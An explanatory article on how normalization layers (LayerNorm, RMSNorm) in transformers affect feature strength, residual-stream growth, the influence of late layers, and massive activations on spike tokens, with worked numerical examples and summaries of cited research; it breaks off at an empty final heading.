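# How normalization layers shape what transformers compute and show

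## What normalization layers compute and where they sit

A normalization layer in a neural network divides a vector, or list of numbers, by its length, so that the vector has a standard size when the next part of the network uses it. Practically every large language model contains dozens of these layers. Engineers added them to make training faster and steadier. The division also affects what the trained model computes, because one very large number in the vector makes all the others smaller after dividing. This matters for interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

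### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token the model keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, and every part of the model adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries whatever earlier parts of the model pass to later ones. Each coordinate of the vector is also called a channel. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 of these channels and passes through 32 layers.

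Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, gives each a score, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the block's neurons. There are typically about four times as many neurons as channels.

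After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Interpretability researchers usually look for meaning in directions of the residual stream rather than in single channels. A feature is a direction that represents some property of the input, such as the text being in French. The farther the residual stream vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A block measures a feature by multiplying the channels by its weights and summing. Doubling the vector would double this sum if the block read the stream directly, but a normalization layer sits between them.

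### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm to shorten training. An earlier method, batch normalization, rescaled each neuron's input using averages over a batch of training examples, so it depended on batch size. It was also poorly suited to recurrent networks, which read sequences of varying length one step at a time. LayerNorm averages over the units of one layer for a single example, so it does the same computation in training and in use. Ba and colleagues applied it mainly to recurrent networks. The transformer, introduced a year later, applied it to the vector now called the residual stream.

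For a vector x with d channels, LayerNorm computes the mean μ of the channels and their standard deviation σ, and outputs for each channel i

yᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

Here σ is the divisor, one number shared by all channels. Each channel has its own gain gᵢ and bias bᵢ, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every input.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm leaves it out, along with the bias:

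yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / r, where r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The divisor r is the root mean square of the channels. Implementations of both layers add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and Sennrich reported that RMSNorm reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent compared with LayerNorm, depending on the model, at similar quality. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

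LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different results for the vector (9, 1, 3, 3), even with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 4, which leaves (5, −3, −1, −1). The squares of these numbers average 9, so LayerNorm divides by the square root, 3, and returns roughly (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). RMSNorm skips the subtraction. The squares of the original numbers average 25, so it divides by 5 and returns (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6).

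Multiplying the input by ten, to (90, 10, 30, 30), also multiplies both divisors by ten, so neither output changes. Ba and colleagues listed this among the properties of LayerNorm. If we instead add 100 to every channel of the original vector, LayerNorm subtracts the shared offset and gives the same output as before, but RMSNorm returns about (1.05, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99), in which the differences between channels have nearly vanished.

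### The sphere, and the direction LayerNorm removes

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) breaks LayerNorm, before gain and bias, into three steps. LayerNorm removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), scales the remainder to length 1, and multiplies it by √d. RMSNorm performs only the last two steps, on the whole vector.

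In the example, the part along the all-ones direction is (4, 4, 4, 4), with length 8. The remainder (5, −3, −1, −1) has length 6, so the full vector has length √(8² + 6²) = 10. LayerNorm divides the remainder by 6/√4 = 3, and RMSNorm divides the full vector by 10/√4 = 5, so both outputs have length 2. In Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096, every vector has length 64 after the division, whatever its original length. All possible outputs therefore lie on a sphere, and a block that takes them as input gets the direction of the stream without its length.

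LayerNorm's outputs always sum to zero before gain and bias, so the sphere they lie on sits within a hyperplane. The gain tilts that hyperplane. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that the direction in which the outputs never vary then has coordinates proportional to 1/gᵢ, so it can be computed from the weights without running the model. RMSNorm has no such direction that follows from its gains alone. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) proves that LayerNorm lowers a Bayesian measure of the model's effective complexity, because part of the next weight matrix cannot affect the output, while RMSNorm leaves the measure unchanged.

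In six of the seven models Gupta and colleagues tested, subtracting the mean would remove almost nothing from the residual stream. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through five models with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones direction before normalization. The angle averaged about 90 degrees, with very little spread, in every model except GPT-2 XL. They also trained GPT-2-style models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, one set with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm. The angles were about 90 degrees at the checkpoints they examined, so the GPT-2 architecture alone probably doesn't explain the exception.

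They also tested randomly chosen directions for comparison, and the angles were again about 90 degrees. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular, and random pairs stray from 90 degrees by only about one degree. The all-ones direction appears to be an ordinary direction, and deleting one ordinary direction out of thousands has very little effect on a model. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

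The mean subtraction can also be exactly redundant. If a linear layer's weights are suitably centered, its outputs always have mean zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives conditions under which a network with centered weights can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less compute, and still compute the same function. For most questions about a trained model, one analysis of the division can therefore cover both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

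### Before the block, after it, or both

Transformers differ in where they place normalization around a block. In the formulas below, x is the residual stream, F is an attention or MLP block, and Norm is either kind of normalization layer.

| Placement | What one block does to the stream | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | x ← Norm(x + F(x)) | the original Transformer (2017), BERT |
| Pre-norm | x ← x + F(Norm(x)) | GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, GPT-OSS |
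| Sandwich, or peri-norm | x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, GLM-4 |
| Output only | x ← x + Norm(F(x)) | OLMo 2 |

Some papers also use the name post-norm for OLMo 2's arrangement. It differs from the original because the stream itself stays unnormalized.

Pre-norm is the most common arrangement in current open models. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 open models from nine families, 12 of which were pre-norm. They chose the models for variety and did not survey every open model, but *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which argues for a return to post-norm, also calls pre-norm the modern standard.

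Transformers switched from post-norm to pre-norm because pre-norm models are easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that in a freshly initialized post-norm transformer, the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, are large near the output. Training then goes wrong unless it begins with a warm-up, a period of very small steps. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm gradients were stable from the start, so those models could train without warm-up. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared the two placements over more than a thousand training runs, on models of up to 134 million parameters, and found post-norm consistently harder to tune.

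A drawback of pre-norm is that the stream tends to grow longer with depth, because it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added, and nothing rescales that sum. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in an earlier version of their paper on LayerNorm's geometry, measured this growth and found it extreme in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Normalization reduced the spread in length between vectors by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model. A pre-norm model also needs one extra normalization layer after the last block, so that the unembedding does not receive the stream at its full length. Llama 3 8B therefore has 65 normalization layers, two for each of its 32 layers and one at the end.

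A longer stream is also harder for a block to redirect, even when the block reads it through a normalization layer that removes its length. If a block adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10, it can change the stream's direction by at most about 6 degrees; at length 100, the limit is about 0.6 degrees. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule for a simplified transformer with only attention blocks. Under pre-norm, the speed at which a token's direction changes is divided by the length of its vector. Under post-norm, the length is constant, so this slowdown does not occur.

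These drawbacks have revived interest in the alternatives. Srivastava and Kanan trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with several normalization placements, running each placement only once at that size. Sandwich models averaged 51.6 percent on a set of standard tests and pre-norm models averaged 48.0 percent, while post-norm models failed to converge properly. *KiteNorm* (2026) proposes a way to stabilize post-norm and reports that an earlier attempt, KEEL, still falls short of strong pre-norm baselines. For now, results about pre-norm models apply to most open models.

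### Folding, and why interpretability research set the layer aside

In a pre-norm model a matrix multiplication comes directly after each normalization layer, and most of the layer can disappear into that matrix. Multiplying channel i by its gain and then by a weight gives the same result as multiplying it once by the product of the two, so a researcher can scale the weights in advance and set every gain to 1. The bias adds the same vector for every input, which the matrix turns into another constant. Subtracting the mean is also a fixed linear operation, and it merges with the matrix in the same way. What remains is

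output = (x · W*) / σ(x) + b*

where W* and b* are the adjusted weights and bias. In the sandwich arrangement this covers only the first of the two normalization layers, since the result of the second goes straight into the stream with no matrix of its own.

Folding discards no information but hides some in the weights. In Llama 2 7B, Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains before the MLP blocks rise almost steadily with depth, and that about 99 percent of channels follow nearly the same curve. The rest depart from it sharply, and a few of those have gains near zero in every layer, which nearly removes them from the blocks' input.

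The divisor σ(x) cannot go into the matrix, because it is different for every token and every input. Multiplying a vector by ten leaves a normalization layer's output unchanged but makes any fixed matrix's output ten times as large, so no choice of weights can reproduce the division.

Early work on circuits, small groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, mostly set normalization aside. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their simplified models, "We also ignore layer normalization", explaining that the layer can be merged into the neighboring weights, apart from a variable scaling. In an appendix, they treat that scaling as a factor that reweights all the paths through a given normalization layer, and they note that it makes paths through different normalization layers hard to compare. This order of work was sensible in 2021, since attention heads were poorly understood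 and the divisor seemed like a minor detail. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the same algebra with σ(x) held constant, which makes the layer a linear map.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* describes LayerNorm as a long-standing hindrance to interpretability because its nonlinearity makes the model difficult to split into circuits. The shortcut of holding the divisor at its measured value is exact for a single recorded run. But once a researcher removes a component or changes its output, the vector usually has a new length, so the model would use a different divisor.

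## How one shared divisor sets the strength of every feature

The divisor depends on the whole vector, so when a block adds a large vector to the residual stream, every feature already there becomes weaker in the next block's normalized input. The size of this effect follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

Let x be the stream and ‖x‖ its length. With the gains folded into the next matrix, RMSNorm multiplies x by √d/‖x‖. A block that measures a feature along the direction f then gets

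reading of f = √d · (f · x) / ‖x‖

where f · x is the amount of the feature in the stream. Suppose a block adds a vector u at right angles to x, and u contains none of f. The amount f · x stays the same, but the stream's length rises to √(‖x‖² + ‖u‖²). The new reading is the old one multiplied by

‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + ‖u‖²)

If x has length 10 and u is perpendicular to it with length 30, their sum has length √1000, or about 31.6. After normalization, every existing feature has 10/31.6, or about 32 percent, of its former strength, although its size in the residual stream hasn't changed. The formula also holds for LayerNorm if lengths are measured after subtracting the mean.

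| Length of the addition, relative to the stream | Strength left to existing features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

A small addition barely weakens the features already in the stream, because the fraction of strength they lose is roughly half the square of the addition's relative length. These losses accumulate, however. A hundred additions, each a tenth as long as the original stream and at right angles to it and to one another, add up to a vector as long as that stream and reduce its features to 71 percent of their original strength. A single addition makes the other features negligible only if it is many times longer than the stream, as massive activations are.

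If u is not at right angles to x, the fraction becomes ‖x‖/‖x + u‖, which can be more than 1. Suppose a stream has two perpendicular features with strengths 8 and 6, and therefore length 10. If a block cancels the first feature, the stream's length falls to 6, and everything left in it, including the second feature, has 10/6, or 167 percent, of its earlier strength after normalization.

### How the output responds to small changes

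The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of its derivatives, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. For RMSNorm, with r as the divisor and g as the vector of gains, it is

J = (1/r) · diag(g) · (I − x xᵀ/‖x‖²)

*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) derives the Jacobian with the gains included. The output of channel i is gᵢxᵢ/r. A change in xⱼ always changes the divisor r, at the rate xⱼ/(d·r), which produces the Jacobian's x xᵀ term. If i and j are the same channel, the numerator also changes.

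The bracket is a projection that removes the part of any change lying along x, so making x 1 percent longer does not change the output. Changes at right angles to x pass through, divided by r, so the same change moves the output one tenth as much when x is ten times as long. LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same form, except that it also removes the all-ones direction.

The vector x = (9, 1, 3, 3) from the previous section has a divisor of 5. With every gain at 1, the Jacobian predicts that adding 1 to the first channel changes the four outputs by about 0.04, −0.02, −0.05 and −0.05. Most of the input change lies along x, so the first output hardly rises, and the third and fourth each fall by more than the first rises.

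*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that one coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes. This is true once the coordinate dominates the vector, because x then points almost exactly along it, and further growth is a change along x, which the Jacobian nearly cancels. While the coordinate is still overtaking the others, its growth does change the output, because it weakens the other features.

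The factor 1/r usually matters more than the projection, which removes only one direction out of thousands. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studied randomly initialized networks of MLP blocks and found that the projection removes a negligible share of the directions the gradient can carry. In trained language models, normalization damps small perturbations overall. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for each part of a transformer and found that attention and MLP blocks amplify these perturbations, while normalization and the residual sum counteract the growth.

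The division also affects training. Zhang and Sennrich showed that when a weight matrix's output goes straight into RMSNorm, larger weights get smaller gradients. This works like an automatic reduction of the learning rate and limits further weight growth.

### Why the division cannot reorder features

The division scales every reading of a vector by the same positive number, so no reading changes sign. If one feature's reading is twice another's before a large addition that contains neither feature, it is still twice as large afterward. The gains and LayerNorm's bias can change the order of two readings, but they are the same for every input, so they can be treated as part of the fixed weights.

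Weakening every reading by the same factor can still change the model's behavior, depending on the operation that follows. Softmax, for example, depends on the differences between scores. If two options have scores 3 apart, softmax gives the higher one a probability of 95 percent. Cutting both scores to 32 percent of their original values narrows the gap to 0.96, and the probability drops to 72 percent.

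In an MLP block, the shared divisor can change which neuron has the larger output. Many MLPs add a fixed bias to each neuron's reading and then apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one neuron has a reading of 3 and a bias of −1, and another has a reading of 1.5 and no bias, so their outputs are 2 and 1.5. If a larger divisor cuts the readings to about 32 percent, they become 0.95 and 0.47, and the outputs become 0 and 0.47. The MLPs in Llama models have no biases, but each neuron multiplies two readings after passing one of them through a smooth nonlinear function. When that one is positive, cutting both readings to about 32 percent reduces the neuron's output to a tenth of its original size or less.

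Normalization also preserves the order of feature strengths only within a single token's vector, because each token has its own divisor. This affects attention heads, which compare many tokens. Suppose one token has 6 units of a feature in a vector of length 10, and another has 5 units in a vector of length 6. The first token has more of the feature before normalization, but the second has more afterward, at 0.83 against 0.6 (leaving out the common factor √d). A large addition to one token's vector can therefore change which token a head attends to most.

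### Scaling the stream partway through

Normalization can also make the relative size of a later block's contribution depend on the scale of the stream. Suppose we multiply the stream x by 10 at some layer. The next block's normalized input does not change, apart from the effect of the tiny constant under the root, so the block still outputs the same vector u. The stream becomes 10x + u, which has the same direction as x + u/10, so the block's contribution relative to the stream is a tenth of what it was.

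If x and u are perpendicular and both have length 10, adding u normally turns the stream by 45 degrees. After the scaling, it turns the stream by about 6 degrees. Every later contribution shrinks in the same proportion. From the second block on, the inputs also differ, because the stream already points in a different direction. Multiplying by a number below 1 makes later blocks count for more. The same arithmetic applies when researchers steer a model by adding vectors to its stream.

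A block cannot correct for this, because normalization removes the stream's length from its input. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) call pre-norm an "implicit inhibitor" because a block can produce a sizable update that has little effect. They argue that training can fit a block's output to the average stream length across tokens, but the block will then add too little to unusually long streams and too much to short ones.

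*SiameseNorm* (2026) includes an experiment similar to the thought experiment above. Adding an RMSNorm directly after the embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, raised the stream's initial size from about 2 to about 45. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got worse by 0.4, even though the RMSNorm was part of the architecture rather than added to a finished model, so the blocks could presumably adapt their weights to the larger stream.

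### How the stream grows with depth

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of how fast a pre-norm model's residual stream grows with depth. If L blocks each add an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the total has a length of about √L. After 64 blocks the length is about 8, and the next block would have to write a vector of that length to replace what is there. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from a fuller model of pre-norm transformers, in which the variance of the stream rises linearly with the number of layers.

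The residual stream can grow faster than this in trained models. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the stream's length at every layer of several models. In GPT-2 XL, it grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. A feature written at layer 5 that no later block reinforces would therefore have about a fifth of its original strength after normalization at layer 41.

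Most of this growth seems to come from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of standard size into GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks, the outputs grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. The weights that determine what attention heads write also grew roughly exponentially with depth. The match with real inputs was incomplete, since the random ones produced much larger outputs and activated about four times as many neurons.

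Heimersheim and Turner's favored explanation for the stream's growth is that a model can overshadow old information more easily than it can delete it. To cancel a feature, a block has to write its exact opposite, at the size the feature has in the unnormalized stream. The block has access only to the feature's size relative to the whole, so it would also need the divisor. Writing new information slightly larger at every layer doesn't require the divisor, and the old information becomes a smaller share of the stream. This is a guess about why growth would be useful, and they did not test it directly. They also found that the stream shrinks across some layers in certain EleutherAI models, which would be surprising if cancellation were always hard. They suggest that those models may be able to predict the divisor.

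Another of their calculations shows that if GPT-2 XL's blocks wrote only at right angles to the stream, their outputs would be far too small to explain the growth, so some of what they write must point along the existing stream. That part strengthens existing features and the divisor together, so it lengthens the stream without making those features fade. This limits how much fading the growth implies, and the figure of one fifth applies only to features that later blocks do not change.

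Stream lengths also differ greatly between models and between tokens. Gupta and colleagues recorded an average length across all layers of 237 in GPT-2 XL, 44 in Llama 2 7B and 12 in Llama 3 8B. The longest vectors measured about 7,200, 3,300 and 550 respectively. So in Llama 3 8B, the same block output would change the direction of the longest vector about 45 times less than that of a vector of average length.

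### Why late layers have little effect

As the stream grows, early features fade if the blocks' outputs grow with it, and late blocks lose influence if they don't. Late blocks lose influence in Llama 3.1 70B. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the stream on ten grade-school math problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and partly recovered in the last few layers. The paper suggests that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, is one reason late blocks don't write larger vectors to compensate.

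A small contribution can still be useful. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of the model, the computations of later layers and the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. But the prediction for the current token got worse by about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current token's probabilities and does not compute intermediate results for other layers to use.

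Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of late layers to pre-norm. The derivative of a pre-norm block, including the addition back into the stream, is the identity matrix plus a term that contains the Jacobian above. That Jacobian shrinks as the divisor grows, so the derivative approaches the identity and the block passes its input through nearly unchanged. They observed this in the deep layers of Llama 2 7B. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

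To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several models. In pre-norm models from the Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek families, removing a deep layer often had almost no effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, which uses post-norm, removing deep layers did the most damage. BERT-Large differs from the pre-norm models in many other ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalization was placed, and found the same contrast.

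This is good evidence that placement matters, but a multiple-choice test may make the late layers look more dispensable than they are. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely lowered its MMLU score but hurt its performance on math.

Extra layers become less effective as models get deeper. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best-fitting linear map raised the model's loss by more than 10 percent. In the paper's results table, all 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest were. The paper's text instead gives 75 percent for the shallowest model and 53 percent for the deepest, but the share falls with depth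 either way. The deepest model had about 2.6 times as many parameters as the shallowest, but its perplexity was only slightly better, at 13.47 against 13.72.

Late layers may help mainly by averaging out errors. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel.

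Several groups have tried to restore the late layers' influence. Sun and colleagues multiply the normalized vector in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so late blocks add less to the residual stream and it grows more slowly. This improved training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no sign that models with this change use their late layers more, so the improvement may have another cause.

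Figliolia and Millidge instead keep the stream's direction and length separate, so that each block turns the direction by a controlled amount. Their models outperformed standard ones, most clearly at large depths, where the standard models' streams were up to 120 times longer. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain sum of block outputs with a learned weighting that depends on the input. In a larger model, with 48 billion parameters, the sizes of the blocks' outputs became more even across depth, and scores rose on every task they tested.

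The shrinking influence of late blocks also has benefits. Everett shows that post-norm keeps each block's influence constant, but the gradient collapses onto a few directions as it passes through many blocks. Under pre-norm, the influence declines and the collapse levels off. Karagodin and colleagues found a related advantage in a simplified attention model, where tokens gradually converge on a single direction. The tokens' remaining movement decays exponentially with depth under post-norm but only as the inverse cube of depth under pre-norm, so tokens stay distinct through more layers under pre-norm.

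### What normalization can compute by itself

Because the divisor depends on the input, normalization is a nonlinear function, and networks can compute with it even if they have no other nonlinearity. The simplest case is a vector (t, c) with a variable t and a fixed number c. Dividing by its length gives

t / √(t² + c²)  and  c / √(t² + c²)

The first output rises from −1 to 1 as t increases and is steepest near zero. When c is small compared with typical values of t, this output acts as a soft version of the sign function, sorting a continuous quantity such as temperature into "hot" and "cold". The second output is largest when t is zero and falls off equally on both sides, so it separates extreme values from ordinary ones, as an absolute value would.

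The second output is enough to solve XOR, a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. No straight line separates the classes. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, do it in four steps:

1. Rotate the points by 45 degrees, so that the first class lies on the vertical axis and the second has one point on each side of it.
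2. Move every point vertically to height 0.5. The first class is now at (0, 0.5), and the second at about (±0.71, 0.5).
3. Divide each vector by its length. The first class moves to height 1 and the second to about 0.58.
4. Use only the height, which now separates the two classes.

Every step except the third is linear. The third does not violate the rule about order, because each point is a separate vector with its own divisor.

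Ni and colleagues extend the method to any set of m labeled samples. They first place all the samples on a line and choose two with the same label. They then shift the samples so that those two lie at equal distances on either side of zero, and normalization gives the two the same height, which merges them. Repeating this merges each class into a single point. For two classes it takes at most m − 2 rounds, and with more classes an extra step prevents samples with different labels from merging. A network of linear layers and LayerNorms that is three neurons wide, with depth proportional to m, can therefore classify any m samples correctly. They also prove that such a network with L layers has a VC dimension of at least L + 2, meaning it can label some set of L + 2 points in every possible way.

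The theorem shows what suitable weights could do, but those weights are explicitly constructed rather than learned in training. The construction is also close to a lookup table, since it may need another layer for each additional sample, and Llama 3 8B has only 65 normalization layers.

In a full-size transformer, the length of everything else in the stream plays the role of c. If a feature is a tenth as long as the rest, its strength after normalization is within 0.5 percent of what a purely linear layer would give. Normalization makes a feature's response noticeably nonlinear only when that feature is comparable in size to all the others combined.

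## How massive activations make a token's vector nearly constant

In most large language models, a few channels of a few tokens hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these values massive activations, and the tokens that have them spike tokens. The first token of a text is almost always a spike token, and delimiters such as periods and newlines sometimes are. Normalization divides a spike token's vector by its length, which leaves little besides the huge values. Those values are nearly the same in every text, so the next block receives almost the same input whatever the token was.

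*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) counted a value as massive if it was above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

### Early blocks write the spike and late blocks cancel it

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the three largest channels through every block of several Llama and Qwen models. The token that will become a spike token starts with values of ordinary size. One or two early blocks then write huge values into a few of its channels. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table counts attention and MLP blocks separately, so block 4 is the MLP of layer 2.

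| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that write the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The blocks in between typically write 100 to 1,000 times less into these channels, so nothing removes the spike from the residual stream and it persists. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this with networks that lack residual connections, where massive activations still emerged in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

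A block needs to match a feature's size to cancel it, but normalization usually removes that information from the block's input. A spike has nearly the same size in every text, so a late block could learn that size during training. The match doesn't have to be exact. In a stream with 4,096 channels, most of them of size 1, canceling a spike of 2,000 with an error of 1 percent leaves a value of 20, which reduces the other channels by only about 5 percent after normalization.

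### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

All the blocks that write the spike in the table are MLPs. In Llama and Qwen models, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the normalized vector h, taken with learned vectors a and b:

neuron output = SiLU(a · h) × (b · h)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. When a · h is large and positive, the neuron's output is close to (a · h)(b · h). If both dot products double, the output roughly quadruples.

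The MLP then adds up its neurons' outputs, with a different set of weights for each channel. If SiLU left every reading unchanged, the amount written to channel k would be hᵀSₖh, where Sₖ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the model's weights. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this matrix has one eigenvalue λₖ far larger than the rest if k is a spike channel. A single direction s, the matching eigenvector, then determines nearly all of the output:

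output in channel k ≈ λₖ · (s · h)²

With the gains folded into the weights, h has length √d and s has length 1. So s · h equals √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and

output in channel k ≈ λₖ · d · cos² θ

The last line of the paper's derivation omits the square, giving √d · cos θ, but the previous line contains (s · h)², which leads to the formula above.

With 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has an average cos² θ of 1/4,096, so it produces an output of about λₖ. A vector at 60 degrees to s has a cos² θ of 1/4 and produces 1,024 times as much. Few tokens spike because few have vectors that close to s. The spike channels spike together because they have nearly the same direction s, and their values keep a fixed ratio because each is proportional to its own λₖ.

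### How well the amplifier account holds up in other models

The assumption that SiLU barely changes its input doesn't hold in most models tested. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared SiLU's inputs and outputs for spike tokens in six models and found them similar only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.23.

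The output still grows quadratically, but for a slightly different reason. If one channel of the normalized input has a very large value x, every reading grows in proportion to x. SiLU makes a neuron's first reading nearly zero if it is negative and leaves it nearly unchanged if it is positive. The neuron then multiplies its two readings, so its output is either close to zero or nearly proportional to x². Mao and colleagues used this to prove that the MLP's output approaches a fixed vector times x².

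In each of the six models, Mao and colleagues also traced the trigger to one channel of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in this channel and less than 2 in every other channel. The other tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1 in channel 894. To check that the channel causes massive activations, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors with a few large entries. Moving the largest entry to channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other channels did not.

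The sign of the value also matters. Setting channel 894 of the first token to −25 removed the massive activations, while +25 kept them. A pure square would give the same result for both, so SiLU's switching is part of the mechanism.

### Why almost any token spikes in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item of seven models in first position. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items became spike tokens, including 31,887 of the 32,000 in Llama 2 7B. The same items rarely spiked in later positions. Most of the items that did not spike in first position were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training.

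The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. The attention block therefore multiplies the token's normalized vector by the same matrix for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this matrix turns almost any embedding toward the trigger direction s. Later tokens receive mixtures that change with the text, so they are not consistently turned toward s.

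Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, point to another difference. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. If the vectors a head copies all have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, the expected squared length of the mixture is

ρ + (1 − ρ) · (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the attention weights. For the first token the sum is 1, and so is the length. If ρ is 0.25 and a later token attends equally to four tokens, the squared length is about 0.44 and the length about 0.66.

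In Llama 3.1 8B, the first attention block's output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at position 64. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the average lengths at the first two positions were 1.04 and 1.03. An MLP probably can't separate those two positions by length alone, so the more consistent direction of the first token's output likely matters more than its length.

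Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens. This was enough to turn it into an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Making the token's vector longer did not turn it into a sink, as expected if normalization removes that length.

Delimiters seem to reach the trigger direction in a similar way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of periods and newlines line up with the early RMSNorm gains, so their normalized vectors are unusually long. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

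### What is left of the token after normalization

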